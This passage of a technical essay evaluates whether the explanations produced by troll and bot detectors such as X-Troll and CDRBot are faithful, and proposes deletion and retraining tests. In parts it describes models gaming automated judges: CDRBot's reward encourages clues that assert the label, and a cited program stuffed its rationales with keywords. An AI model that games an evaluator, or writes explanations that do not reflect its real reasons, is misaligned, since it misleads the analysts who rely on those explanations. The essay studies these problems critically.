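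*NEURON* (2026), a clinical system, measures how much of the classifier's attribution its narratives cover, and reports 94 per cent. This check is useful because it compares the text with the classifier, not just with the patient's record. It might still miss the error in the loan narrative, because a text can mention the right factor but reverse its effect.

A stronger approach is to use the classifier to train the writer. In *WeNLEX* (2026), which explains a chest X-ray classifier, a second module turns each explanation back into an image. The training then compares the classifier's output for that image with its original prediction rather than the correct diagnosis, so an explanation of a mistaken prediction should support the mistake. An equivalent for troll detection would have to reconstruct a timeline of posts from two sentences, which probably leave out too much.

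### Summaries written from the selected words

X-Troll's summary generator has a narrower input. It receives the tokens that the selector picked, but as vectors, not as words. These vectors come from one part of the system and the language model that writes the summary expects vectors of a different size, so Tian and colleagues put a small two-layer network between them:

E(r) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁r + b₁) + b₂

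Here r is the vector for the selected text, the W and b terms are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. The language model writes the summary from a start marker, the translated vector E(r) and a marker for the rationale, in that order. E(r) takes the place of a word in the prompt, though it need not match any actual word.

In the paper's algorithm, the classifier's vectors come from the encoder's pass over the whole timeline. If the generator's vectors do too, the summary could draw on posts that are not in the highlights.

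Tian and colleagues do not say how they trained the two-layer network or what example summaries they used. If experts wrote the examples, the network learned to write what experts find convincing. If the training rewarded summaries that let a reader guess the label, it learned to reveal the label. Neither kind of training would teach it why the classifier flagged the account.

Restricting the input usefully limits what the generator can take from the account's 400 posts, but the language model can still add material of its own. A model trained on many reports about troll campaigns could easily produce the Ohio summary's sentence about timing. The label doesn't depend on the summary, so the score would stay at 0.92 even if someone rewrote the summary completely.

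Tian and colleagues evaluated the summaries with G-Eval, which uses a language model to rate text from 1 to 5 against written criteria. They compared summaries with and without the selector for four base models and three campaigns. The selector improved the score in 10 of the 12 pairs. The largest gain in points was from 3.607 to 3.847, and the largest proportional gain was from 2.609 to 2.796, for FLAN-T5 on the Internet Research Agency accounts. The average gain across all 12 pairs was about 0.09 points, and they report no margin of error.

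The separate ratings for Gemma-7B show where the improvement came from. Each cell gives the rating without the selector, then with it.

| Campaign | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, anti-NATO | 2.25, 2.60 | 3.50, 3.35 | 4.90, 4.95 | 3.40, 3.55 |
| Russia, Internet Research Agency | 2.15, 2.65 | 3.25, 3.30 | 4.95, 4.90 | 2.25, 2.30 |
| China, Xinjiang | 2.60, 2.90 | 3.50, 3.50 | 4.90, 4.95 | 3.35, 2.95 |

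Most of the gain was in coherence, meaning that the summaries were better organised. Consistency, the criterion closest to grounding, measures whether the posts support the summary's statements. It fell once, rose slightly once and stayed the same once. For the Xinjiang accounts, the plain average of the four ratings fell from 3.59 to 3.58, although the paper's overall score for the same pair rose from 3.524 to 3.536. The paper does not explain the difference.

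None of the four criteria compares the summary with the classifier. The judge's prompts include the summary, the posts and some background on the campaign, but not the score, the label or the highlighted words. A summary could get 5 on every criterion while giving reasons that had no effect on the flag. The background may also raise the scores of summaries that repeat what people already know about the campaign.

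Automated judges also need to be checked against human ratings. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that a judge of software agents agreed exactly with human labels 80 per cent of the time on the 15 directories used to tune it, but only 51.9 per cent on the full set of 54 repositories. Tian and colleagues report no human ratings of their summaries, so it is hard to know what a gain of 0.09 points would mean to an analyst.

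### Summaries written before the decision

CDRBot writes its description of an account before labelling it. In *Exploring and Distilling Multi-Dimensional Clues for Interpretable Social Bot Detection*, Han, Lu and colleagues (2026) train language models to write short descriptions of an account, which they call clues. A separate model then labels the account from the clues alone. The system detects bots, so its labels indicate whether an account is automated, not whether it belongs to a campaign.

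It starts from one long text that contains the account's profile, follower counts and past posts, along with details of its followers, the accounts it follows and the users it mentions. Four language models, called inspectors, each write one kind of clue from this text:

- User information covers the profile and basic figures, such as a high number of posts with few followers.
- Semantic features cover wording and topics, such as repeated hashtags or personal anecdotes.
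- Interactive situation covers whom the account engages with, and whether it holds real conversations.
- Behavioural pattern covers regularities in activity, such as a stream of links that all follow one template.

No dataset of such clues existed, so the researchers made one. They gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 the data and true label for each of 6,801 accounts from TwiBot-20, a public collection of labeled Twitter accounts. They asked R1 to condense the data into clues that supported the label, and repeated this until R1 could recover the true label from every set of clues.

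R1 classified only 63 per cent of accounts correctly from the raw data alone, so for more than a third of them it was writing evidence for a conclusion it would not have reached itself. Some of that evidence may be good, since knowing the label can make relevant details easier to notice. But R1 had to argue for the given label whether or not the data supported it.

The researchers then filtered the clues. They kept those that changed a language model's answer from wrong, when it read the raw data, to right, and they removed those that named the label. They trained the inspectors to imitate what remained, and after that improved them with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several versions of a text and training makes the higher-scoring versions more likely. The reward for each clue is

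R = 0.7 × R_correct + 0.3 × R_format

R_correct is 1 if a small, fixed language model (Qwen2.5-1.5B) correctly predicts the account's label from the clue alone, and 0 otherwise. R_format is 1 if the clue is between 64 and 196 tokens long, and 0 otherwise. A clue of the right length therefore earns 1.0 if the small model's prediction is correct and 0.3 if it is wrong, regardless of whether the clue is true.

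Finally, Han and colleagues trained another model, the predictor, to label accounts from the four clues, without the posts or the profile. This restriction is an advantage over X-Troll because if no clue mentions the Ohio account's exclamation marks, the predictor has no direct information about them.

However, the guarantee covers only the last step. The inspector reads the whole account and selects what to write. Exclamation marks could lead it to write about "formulaic phrasing", and the predictor would then decide from that phrase without anyone learning what had prompted it. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) deals with the same problem in systems that classify images and text using human-readable concepts. The concept scores can carry information about the label beyond the concepts' stated meaning, and the paper treats this leakage as a failure of faithfulness.

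### How well CDRBot detects bots, and how good its clues are

On TwiBot-20, CDRBot labeled 89.10 per cent of accounts correctly, compared with 86.56 per cent for BotDGT, the best of the graph methods, which analyse the network of connections among accounts. On the larger TwiBot-22, BotDGT did better, with 79.04 per cent to CDRBot's 77.73. The graph methods' scores imply that about 29 per cent of the TwiBot-22 test accounts are bots, so a detector that labeled every account human would be right about 71 per cent of the time.

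CDRBot's F1 of 73.64 on TwiBot-22 is probably not comparable with BotDGT's 56.67. BotDGT's F1 is consistent with its accuracy if it was calculated for bots alone, whereas CDRBot's precision and recall are consistent with its accuracy only if they are averages over bots and humans. Accuracy is a safer basis for comparison, and writing the explanation first seems to have reduced detection accuracy little, if at all.

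Han and colleagues also gave the inspectors' clues to two general reasoning models, Qwen3-Max and o3-mini. On TwiBot-20, both models were right about 57 per cent of the time from the raw data, and 77 to 82 per cent of the time with any one kind of clue. The clues may have pointed to evidence that the models had overlooked. They may also have revealed how an inspector trained on thousands of labeled accounts had classified the account. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

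The researchers checked whether the clues were grounded in each account's data by searching it for the hashtags, user names and examples they cited. For R1's original clues, they found more than 95 per cent of the hashtags and user names and nearly 60 per cent of the examples. Examples often failed to match because R1 had paraphrased them. The trained inspectors did slightly worse. This check catches invented quotations but not wrong interpretations, such as a false claim that an account uses a real hashtag mechanically.

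Six annotators then rated the inspectors' clues, and each average below comes from 200 of them, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Kind of clue | "Faithfulness" | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| User information | 0.825 | 0.928 |
| Semantic features | 0.855 | 0.932 |
| Interactive situation | 0.775 | 0.912 |
| Behavioural pattern | 0.843 | 0.908 |

The grounding scores are encouraging, because people can judge whole statements, not just names. For the first column, annotators judged whether a clue was reasonable and agreed with the account's true category. That is closer to plausibility and doesn't measure faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. In a different setting, Hase and colleagues found that the best predictor of crowd workers' ratings of an explanation was whether it gave away the answer.

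### Predictive faithfulness, and what it rewards

For their automatic tests, Han and colleagues define a clue as faithful if a language model can infer the account's correct category from it. They call this predictive faithfulness and shorten it to "faithfulness" in the rest of the paper. Qwen2.5-1.5B labeled 58.41 per cent of accounts correctly from the raw data and 99.44 per cent from R1's clues.

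Predictive faithfulness measures whether a model other than the classifier can guess an account's true label from the clue. Faithfulness usually means fidelity to the classifier's own decision, so when the classifier is wrong, a faithful explanation should lead the reader to the same wrong answer. Under predictive faithfulness, the sentence "this account is a bot" would get a perfect score for every bot in the dataset without explaining any of the classifier's decisions.

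*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) also uses true labels in one of its measures, for practical reasons, but counts only how much the explanation helps in guessing the label, compared with the input alone. This measures the explanation's quality but still doesn't show which parts of the input the model used. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) shows how far an explanation's text can diverge from the model's internal representation of it. Ananthula and Kumarappan trained a small model so that the correct answer to a programming question could be read from its internal representation of its own explanation. This worked 98.6 per cent of the time, but the explanations were fluent descriptions of unrelated algorithms.

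Hase and colleagues have another name for an explanation from which an observer can guess a model's output without seeing the input: they call it label leakage. Their training penalises it. If p is the observer's probability for the model's output ŷ, x is the input and e is the explanation, their reward is

α · p(ŷ | x, e) − (1 − α) · p(ŷ | e)

The first term rewards an explanation that helps someone who can also see the input, and the second penalizes one that reveals the answer by itself. CDRBot's R_correct resembles the second term, but it has the opposite sign and uses the true label instead of the model's output.

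This difference is partly unavoidable. CDRBot's predictor sees only the clues, so it would be useless if they revealed nothing about the label. Hase and colleagues don't consider leakage bad in itself either, and they estimate that explanations written by people leak the answer about 85 per cent of the time in one dataset and 97 per cent in another. Good evidence should point to a conclusion, but a clue can also lead the small model to the right label by stating the conclusion, and CDRBot's reward is the same in both cases.

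Suppose the Ohio account were in the training data with the label "bot". One clue is that its posts mix family news with doubts about vote counting, and that it has asked the same question thirty times. Another clue of the same length includes the phrase "the hallmark repetition of an automated account pushing election doubt". If the small model labels the account "human" after the first clue and "bot" after the second, the clues score 0.3 and 1.0 respectively. The inspector learns to write more like the second, although the first would give an analyst more to check.

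The paper includes an error of this kind. The official account of a television series is labeled "human", and the clue about it lists its follower count, verified status and long posting history. The clue also describes following so few accounts as typical of institutional or promotional users. The description seems fair, but the small model answered "bot". In training, that clue would have scored 0.3, while one describing the account as authentic would probably have scored 1.0.

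Training rewards the inspector for text that makes one answer obvious, whether that means asserting innocence for accounts labeled human or guilt for those labeled bots. A new account has no label, so the inspector has to predict one. When the prediction is wrong, the analyst may get four confident paragraphs that support a false flag and leave out the evidence against it.

Han and colleagues noticed part of the problem. They report that without length limits, the inspectors' text drifted from detailed analysis towards direct predictions. The minimum of 64 tokens was a sensible response because it rules out a one-line verdict, and the sample clues do contain details that a reviewer could check, such as links posted without comment. However, a clue of that length can still include a verdict.

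They also searched R1's clues for phrases such as "a bot" and "a human", found a leakage rate of 6.37 per cent, and removed those clues before training. Word matching misses rewordings such as "consistent with machines designed for persistent, low-variation output", which one of R1's clues uses to describe an account's behaviour. The paper gives no leakage rate for the clues the inspectors wrote after reinforcement learning, which are the ones the predictor and the analyst would see. The printed examples include "hallmark bot-like behaviors" for a bot and "further supports human authenticity" for a human.

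*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* gives an example of what such pressure can do. A program rewrote prompts to raise scores from an automated judge. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, and the program came to begin every rationale with a fixed preamble full of them. This raised the scores without improving the rationales. CDRBot's clues are much more informative than that preamble, but its inspectors also learn to satisfy an automated judge, the small model.

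Hase and colleagues' penalty is one possible but modest remedy. In one of their settings it cut leakage from about 86 to 75 per cent, and most of the changes in their overall measure of explanation quality were not statistically significant.

### Writing the description without the label

Another remedy is to stop rewarding the model that writes the summary for making the label obvious. *MAG-Bot* (Zhao and Qi, 2026) uses language models without further training, so none of them is rewarded this way. One specialist model examines an account's activity, a second its language and a third its profile and context, and a judge model decides from their written reports alone. But each report states which way the specialist leans and how confidently, so the judge receives three verdicts along with the evidence.

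MAG-Bot classified 70.2 per cent of 585 test accounts correctly, compared with 58.5 per cent for one language model that read everything and 73.3 per cent for XGBoost, a conventional classifier. Bots made up 72 per cent of the test accounts, so labelling every account a bot would have been slightly more accurate than MAG-Bot. Its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 100 of the 164 human accounts. Zhao and Qi acknowledge more false positives on institutional accounts and on real people with a narrow online presence. They attribute these to making the specialists more suspicious of accounts with little personal detail.

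*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), on image recognition, separates description from decision more strictly. A language model not trained on the task describes each image, the system removes the class names from the description, and an independent classifier predicts the class from what remains. A troll detector could work the same way. A fixed model would describe the timeline, and a filter would remove "troll", "bot-like" and similar words so that the classifier could not rely on the describer's verdict.

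A detector trained without the reward would have no way to learn which details matter, and might never mention a space before an exclamation mark. It would probably also be less accurate, since Han and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made all four kinds of clue more informative about the true label than imitation alone did. Nobody has measured how much of that improvement came from better evidence and how much from stating the verdict more plainly.

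## Testing whether the highlighted words drive the decision

Anyone who can run the classifier can check an explanation by editing the Ohio account's timeline and scoring it again. If the three highlighted phrases produced the 0.92, they should produce a similar score on their own, and the score should fall without them. Both tests take little effort, but on a timeline of 400 posts a good explanation can fail them and a bad one can pass.

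### Keeping the highlights and deleting them

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined the two standard measures for a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label. Let m(x) be the model's score for its predicted class on the full text x. Let r be the rationale, and let x∖r be the text without it. Then

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

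Sufficiency is the drop in the model's score when only the rationale is kept, so a small drop supports the rationale. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the rationale is removed, and here a large drop supports it. Either value can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident when its supposed evidence was removed.

Suppose the classifier returns 0.88 for the three phrases alone and 0.85 for the timeline without them. Then

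sufficiency = 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04

comprehensiveness = 0.92 − 0.85 = 0.07

The rationale looks good on sufficiency, because the fifteen words the platform gives as its reason produce nearly the whole score on their own, but it looks bad on comprehensiveness. With those words removed, the account still scores 0.85, above the threshold of 0.80, so the platform would have flagged it anyway.

How bad a result 0.07 is depends partly on the scale. Scores are compressed near 1, so removing a lot of evidence there can barely change them. Converting the scores to odds (the score divided by one minus the score) gives 11.5 for the full timeline and 5.7 without the phrases, so deleting fifteen words halved the odds. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 looks negligible but cuts the odds by a factor of ten. The changes in score and odds are both worth reporting.

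A drop also needs something to compare it with. DeYoung and colleagues ranked the words of each text by importance, deleted the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent in turn, and averaged the drops. They then did the same with the words in random order. The averages for LIME, for attention weights and for the random order differ a great deal between datasets:

| Dataset | Average length in tokens | LIME | Attention | Random order |
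|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking claims | 327 | 0.212 | 0.037 | 0.034 |
| Film reviews | 774 | 0.187 | 0.129 | 0.058 |
| Yes/no questions on Wikipedia passages | 3,583 | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| Reports of clinical trials | 4,761 | 0.006 | −0.002 | −0.001 |

On the fact-checking data, attention did barely better than chance, which a reader could not tell from the figure of 0.037 alone. LIME's figure shrinks as the texts get longer, almost to zero on the clinical trials. Length may not be the only cause, because DeYoung and colleagues could not run BERT on the two longest datasets and used an older, much less accurate network there. Still, the timelines a troll detector reads are even longer. If the Ohio account's 400 posts contain 8,000 words, the three phrases make up less than 0.2 per cent of them, and even the smallest of the five deletions would remove 80 words.

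### When the evidence survives the deletion

Suppose that 240 of the Ohio account's 400 posts make one of three claims in varying words: that the vote count is dishonest, that the author is a mother in Ohio, or that the authorities are hiding something. Deleting "ask who counts the ballots" still leaves "so who's doing the counting?" and dozens of similar posts, so removing the fifteen highlighted words takes away almost none of the classifier's evidence. One would therefore expect a comprehensiveness of 0.07 even if the highlights had identified exactly what the classifier relied on.

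A better test is to delete every post that paraphrases one of the highlighted claims. If the score then fell from 0.92 to 0.31, a drop of 0.61, the platform would no longer flag the account.

That deletion removed more than half of the timeline, though, and any deletion of that size might lower the score. To control for this, the tester can delete 240 posts at random in each of several trials and average the scores. If the average is 0.87, a drop of 0.05, the remaining 0.56 of the original drop comes from which posts the tester deleted rather than how many.

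Random deletion is a weak control because it leaves about 96 of the 240 repetitive posts in place. A stricter control is to delete all the account's posts on another subject, such as school. If the score hardly changes, there is stronger evidence that the highlighted claims drive the decision.

The tester also has to decide what counts as a paraphrase, and a broad enough definition would let almost any explanation pass the test. If every post about family life counts as a paraphrase of "as a mom in Ohio", deleting the paraphrases removes most of the account's posts. The tester should write down the definition before anyone sees the scores. A separate language model could also group the posts by claim, without being shown which words the classifier's explanation highlighted.

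Another weakness of deleting whole posts is that it removes more than the highlighted words. The account might put a space before its exclamation marks mainly when it is angry about elections. Deleting the 240 posts would then remove most of those spaces, and the drop of 0.61 might have nothing to do with ballots or Ohio. To find out, the tester can keep every post and remove only the spaces before the exclamation marks. If the score falls to 0.35 with all the claims intact, the score depended mostly on the punctuation, and the highlights were wrong.

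Deleting single words is a weak test for an account with a long timeline, because the same content may appear in hundreds of posts. It makes sense to delete every statement of a claim, whole posts, or every instance of a signal such as a punctuation habit, and to compare each drop in the classifier's score with the drop from random deletions of the same size.

Other long texts have the same problem. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, illustrate it with a short review: "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a test hides "great", the second sentence still shows that the review is positive. To fix this, they recompute the importance of every word after each deletion. Once "great" is gone, a faithful method should point to "liked", and the next round removes that too.

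They tried this on eight datasets, two of which contain repetitive medical records of about 2,200 tokens. On the diabetes records, the gradient method was found faithful only when the researchers recomputed the importance scores between deletions, because the repetition otherwise hid the method's success. No method was consistently the best, and the results depended on both the task and the model. A developer who reads that LIME or attention did well on film reviews therefore has little reason to assume the same for troll accounts.

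The recomputing step would suit the Ohio account. The tester deletes the highlighted phrases, generates new highlights, deletes those, and repeats until the score falls below 0.80. If the new highlights are other wordings of the same three claims, the original explanation identified the right evidence but missed some instances of it. If the second round highlights something unrelated, the original explanation also left out a different kind of evidence.

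### Inputs unlike anything in training

The main objection to all these tests is that the edited text is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. A classifier trained only on whole timelines has had no examples of fifteen words on their own, or of an account with every mention of elections removed. Its score on such a text may reflect how unusual the text is more than the loss of evidence.

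Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be for images. Their network classified 76.68 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with a uniform colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. They then trained new networks on photographs damaged in the same way, and these networks reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information was therefore still there, and about five sixths of the original fall came from the first network's unfamiliarity with damaged photographs.

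They also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones at the top. Deleting features in that order quickly lowered the existing model's accuracy, which made the ranking look fairly good. When they retrained the model after each deletion, its accuracy didn't fall until all 12 useless features were gone.

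Unfamiliar inputs can affect both of the Ohio account's numbers. The score of 0.88 for three phrases supports the highlights only if the classifier usually gives fifteen words a much lower score. If it returns 0.86 for fifteen words picked at random from the same timeline, the highlights have added only 0.02. In the deletion test, unfamiliar inputs can lower the score instead. If a classifier has learned to treat short timelines as genuine, as one trained on the X-Troll data might, cutting posts will lower the score whatever they contained. Comparing the result with random deletions of the same size controls for the shorter timeline, but not for the odd gaps left by removing the highlighted text.

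### Retraining after the deletion

Hooker and colleagues proposed a procedure called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It deletes the supposedly important features from every training and test example, trains a new model on what remains, and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained after random deletions. Retraining means that the edited inputs are no longer unfamiliar to the model. Hooker and colleagues applied ROAR to common attribution methods on three image datasets and found that the basic methods did no better than random deletion. Only two methods clearly beat it, and both combine many noisy estimates.

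The drawback is that ROAR tests a retrained model, not the original. If the retrained model does badly, the deleted features probably mattered to the original too, as Hooker and colleagues argue. But if it does well, it may have found evidence that the original ignored. Suppose a troll detector relied entirely on mentions of ballots. A detector retrained without those posts might do just as well using posting style. ROAR would then give the ballot highlights a poor result, even though they correctly showed what the original detector relied on.

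Repetition also causes problems here, so Madsen and colleagues combined retraining with recomputed importance scores. On the artificial dataset with four informative features, ordinary ROAR underrated an explanation that the combined method rated correctly, because the four features carried the same information and the retrained model performed just as well after some of them were removed.

Retraining can also introduce new clues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained model can use the positions of the missing pixels. In text, the blanks left where a selector removed campaign slogans might reveal the label almost as well as the slogans did. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found another distortion, a persistent bias in favour of blurry attributions. The nearest equivalent for a timeline might be highlights that cover whole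 posts instead of just the words that matter, though it is unclear whether the bias carries over to text.

ROAR also requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues needed 540 modified datasets to compare 18 methods, and trained five networks on each. Madsen and colleagues considered the approach feasible for small language models but difficult for large ones, and infeasible with slow attribution methods such as SHAP. Because the result is an average over a whole dataset, ROAR could help a developer choose between two ways of highlighting troll timelines, but it can't show an analyst whether the three phrases explain this particular flag.

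### Training with gaps, and planting a signal

Another way to deal with unfamiliar inputs takes less computation. While training the detector, the developer deletes random words, posts and groups of posts from the timelines, sometimes a few and sometimes nearly all. Because the classifier has been trained on timelines with gaps, the tester can later edit an account's timeline without retraining it. Unlike ROAR, this method tests the classifier that the platform will use. The gaps should be equally common in troll and genuine accounts, or the classifier will learn to use them to tell the two apart.

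Nguyen and colleagues' disaster classifier comes close to this, since it trains on masked tweets. They report a comprehensiveness of 0.514 and a sufficiency of 0.072, both excellent. However, they measured the drop in the classifier's performance over the whole test set, not the drop in its score on each tweet, so these figures aren't comparable with the 0.07 and 0.04 for the Ohio account.

The classifier had also trained only on tweets with the rationale left in, so some of the 0.514 may come from masked tweets being new to it. The task was also easier, because a single tweet rarely repeats information, and deletion therefore works much better on it than on 400 posts. In one example, masking the rationale "204 person killed and 1600 injured" leaves "Pics from Iran" and "by #earthquake".

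A developer can also build a test case in which the words driving the decision are known. The developer takes a copy of the training data, adds a meaningless string such as "qzx" to the timelines of most troll accounts and no genuine ones, and trains a copy of the classifier on it. Adding "qzx" to a genuine account's timeline should now raise its score sharply, say from 0.10 to 0.90. If it does, the copy relies on the string, and a faithful explanation of the new score has to highlight it.

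Madsen and colleagues considered this kind of test the most valid of the earlier approaches they reviewed. They describe how Bastings and colleagues added misleading cues to real datasets and checked whether attribution methods found them. The results again depended on the model and the task. Madsen and colleagues' criticism is that a model may behave very differently on examples with a planted cue than on ordinary ones. A highlighter that finds "qzx" every time can detect one strong, unusual word, but it may still miss a weak tendency spread over hundreds of posts.

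It would also be worth planting a harder signal, such as a space before every exclamation mark, which has no meaning and appears all over the timeline. X-Troll's selector would be interesting to test this way, since its word vectors can carry information about the rest of the timeline. If the copy learned to flag accounts by their spacing but the highlights still showed phrases about ballots, the developer would know not to trust the highlights for signals of that kind.

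### When the tests disagree

Even with perfect controls, the tests can give different answers, because they measure different things. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved this for sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third measure called infidelity. Infidelity applies to explanations that give each word a number, as LIME and SHAP do. It is the average squared gap between the drop that those numbers predict and the drop that actually occurs:

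infidelity = E[(φ · I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

Here φ is the list of importance values, I describes an edit to the input, and s is the model's score. The product φ · I is the predicted drop in the score, s(x) − s(x − I) is the actual drop, and E is the average over many edits. A lower value is better because it means the predicted drops are closer to the actual ones.

Their proof uses an example with four features, which could also be four phrases, A to D, in a timeline. With scores rescaled from 0 to 1, the full text scores 1.00. Deleting A alone lowers the score by 0.60, B by 0.15, C by 0.10 and D by 0.05. Three explanations assign different importance values to the phrases, and each highlights the two phrases it rates most important.

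| Highlighted phrases | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B and C | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| C and D | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each explanation is best on one measure. The explanation that highlights A and B has zero infidelity because its values are exactly the four drops in score from deleting one phrase at a time. But A and B alone score only 0.05, so it has the worst sufficiency of the three. Phrase A adds a lot to a text that already contains the other phrases, but very little to B alone. The result doesn't depend on unusual model behaviour, since adding a phrase never lowers the score in this example.

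Shanklin and colleagues argue against looking for the one correct measure and dropping the others. In their view, faithfulness requires an explanation to be accurate about the model, but a set of highlighted words can be read as more than one claim about the model. It could mean "the score depends on these words" or "these words are enough for the score", and both can be reasonable readings. Someone therefore has to choose a reading and justify it by how people will use the explanation.

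Their case study is about credit. A US lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for choosing them. The method compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and uses a technique related to SHAP to divide the difference in score among factors such as credit history and missed payments. The lender then gives the factors with the largest shares as its reasons.

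Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points of risk, but only when they occur together. Missed payments independently add 3 points, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method splits the joint effect evenly, giving 2 points to each factor in the pair, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either factor in the pair would remove all 4 points. If the lender's record of credit use contained a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check that record.

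Scoring each factor by what happens when it alone changes would fix this case but fail in others. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors score zero. The Ohio account is an extreme example, with 240 repeated posts that can stand in for one another. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a rule that handles both cases, but they conclude that a lender who divides joint effects among the factors has to explain why that suits the purpose of the notice.

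They are more definite about the reference profile. They favour comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified, rather than with an ideal borrower, because the notice explains why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it. For a flagged account, the equivalent would be a genuine account scoring just below 0.80, perhaps one belonging to a real campaigner who posts angrily about elections. Comparing the Ohio account with a random user who posts about football would mostly show that the Ohio account is political.

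The choice of test also depends on how analysts use the highlights. Sufficiency is relevant for analysts who have time to read only the highlights, because they need to know that the highlights alone would have produced roughly the same score. Comprehensiveness by claim is the right measure for an analyst who has found an innocent explanation for the highlighted posts and needs to know whether the classifier would still flag the account without them. Infidelity matters if the screen shows numbers, such as "+0.15" next to a phrase, because analysts will take them as predictions of what the phrase contributed.

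I expect most platforms to need comprehensiveness by claim more than the others, because reviewing a flag mostly means looking for innocent explanations of the evidence.

### What a small sufficiency score can hide

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) gives reasons to be careful with the Ohio account's apparently encouraging sufficiency score of 0.04. The researchers tested whether rationales with good sufficiency scores are also the ones that help a classifier learn. They used four small language models and words that people had marked as evidence in six datasets, including hate speech, film reviews and arguments on political topics.

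They trained each model normally, and then again with a penalty that pushed its attention towards the marked words. If sufficiency measures how informative a rationale is, this extra guidance should help most where sufficiency is best, but that pattern did not appear reliably. BERT showed a correlation in the expected direction (−0.49), but with only six data points it was far from statistically significant. The other three models showed weak correlations or none. Good sufficiency also did not predict how easily a model could learn to find the marked words.

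For individual texts, the pattern tended to reverse. Kamp and colleagues compared the tenth of texts with the largest drops to the tenth with the smallest. On the task where guidance had helped BERT most, the guided model's accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the texts with the largest drops, whose rationales look worst by the usual reading.

Part of that may come from how they measured it. They used the drop in the score for the correct label, and a model that gets a text wrong usually gives that label a low score to begin with, so it can't drop much. But their main conclusion doesn't depend on this. They argue that sufficiency mostly reflects how the rest of the text affects the prediction, and they rename it "contextual impact". In one film review, the words "the greatest family-oriented" scored as more positive alone than the full sentence did, because the other words lowered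 the score.

A timeline has much more context than a sentence. The Ohio account's sufficiency of 0.04 could mean that the other posts hardly affect the score, or that 200 posts about elections raise the score while 160 about school lunches and the weather lower it by nearly as much. An analyst would want to know about the second case because it includes much evidence that the account is genuine. Deleting each group of posts separately would reveal it.

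Kamp and colleagues tested people's rationales rather than a model's own highlights, and their largest model had about 160 million parameters, so the result may not hold for detectors built on much larger models. Scores were similar whether they deleted the context or replaced it with blanks. This makes testing simpler, since the method of removal may matter less than what is removed.

### A test for an account-level classifier

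A developer could combine these methods into one procedure. The numbers below are suggestions, and a platform with more accounts should use more.

1. State what the highlights assert. Decide whether they mean "the flag depends on these claims", "these words are enough for the flag", or both. Set the results that would count as a pass before running anything.
2. Choose at least 200 accounts that the classifier did not train on. Include correct flags, false flags and accounts just below the threshold, from several campaigns, and keep the groups separate in the results.
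3. Record the score for each full timeline, using only the posts that the classifier really reads.
4. Enter the highlighted words as new text and score them, without reusing word vectors from the full timeline. Compare the result with an equal number of random words from the same account.
5. Delete the evidence in widening steps: the highlighted words, then every exact repeat, then every paraphrase of the same claims. Have someone who hasn't seen the scores decide what counts as a paraphrase.
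6. Repeat each deletion at random, with the same number of posts and words, at least 20 times. Also delete one complete topic that the highlights don't mention. Report how far the drop exceeds these controls.
7. Change possible signals that no phrase would show, such as spacing, spelling habits and the number of posts, while leaving the claims in place. A large drop here means that the highlights have missed something.
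8. Train a copy of the classifier on timelines with random gaps and repeat steps 3 to 7 on it. If the results change a lot, unfamiliar inputs probably distorted the first set.
9. Train another copy with a planted signal, confirm that the copy uses it, and count how often the highlights find it. Use one planted word and one habit that runs through the whole timeline.
10. Report the spread of results as well as the average, and the share of flags that fall below the threshold at each step. Show separately how the highlights do on false flags.

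Most of the steps need only repeated scoring. Steps 8 and 9 need training runs, but a developer only has to do them once for each version of the classifier, not for each flag. The separate results for false flags matter most to analysts, because they need to see what caused the classifier's errors.

Tian and colleagues report no test of this kind for X-Troll. They say the selected tokens influence the classification most strongly, but neither the paper nor its appendix gives a sufficiency or comprehensiveness score, or any result from deleting the highlighted words.

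X-Troll's design doesn't exempt it from faithfulness tests either. DeYoung and colleagues did not run their tests on select-then-predict models, which they regarded as faithful by construction. But they noted that this assumes separate networks for selecting and predicting, which X-Troll doesn't have.

The paper gives examples but does not test whether the highlighted words drive the decision. In a post from a real troll account, the selector highlighted "leaders of the gangs" and "provocations", which Tian and colleagues take as a sign that it detects propaganda techniques. In a post from a genuine user whom X-Troll wrongly flagged, it highlighted "human civilization", and they conclude that abstract political language caused the error. This is plausible, and they could have checked it by removing that phrase and others like it from the user's timeline and seeing whether X-Troll still classified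 the user as a troll.

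## Testing whether the written summary matches the decision

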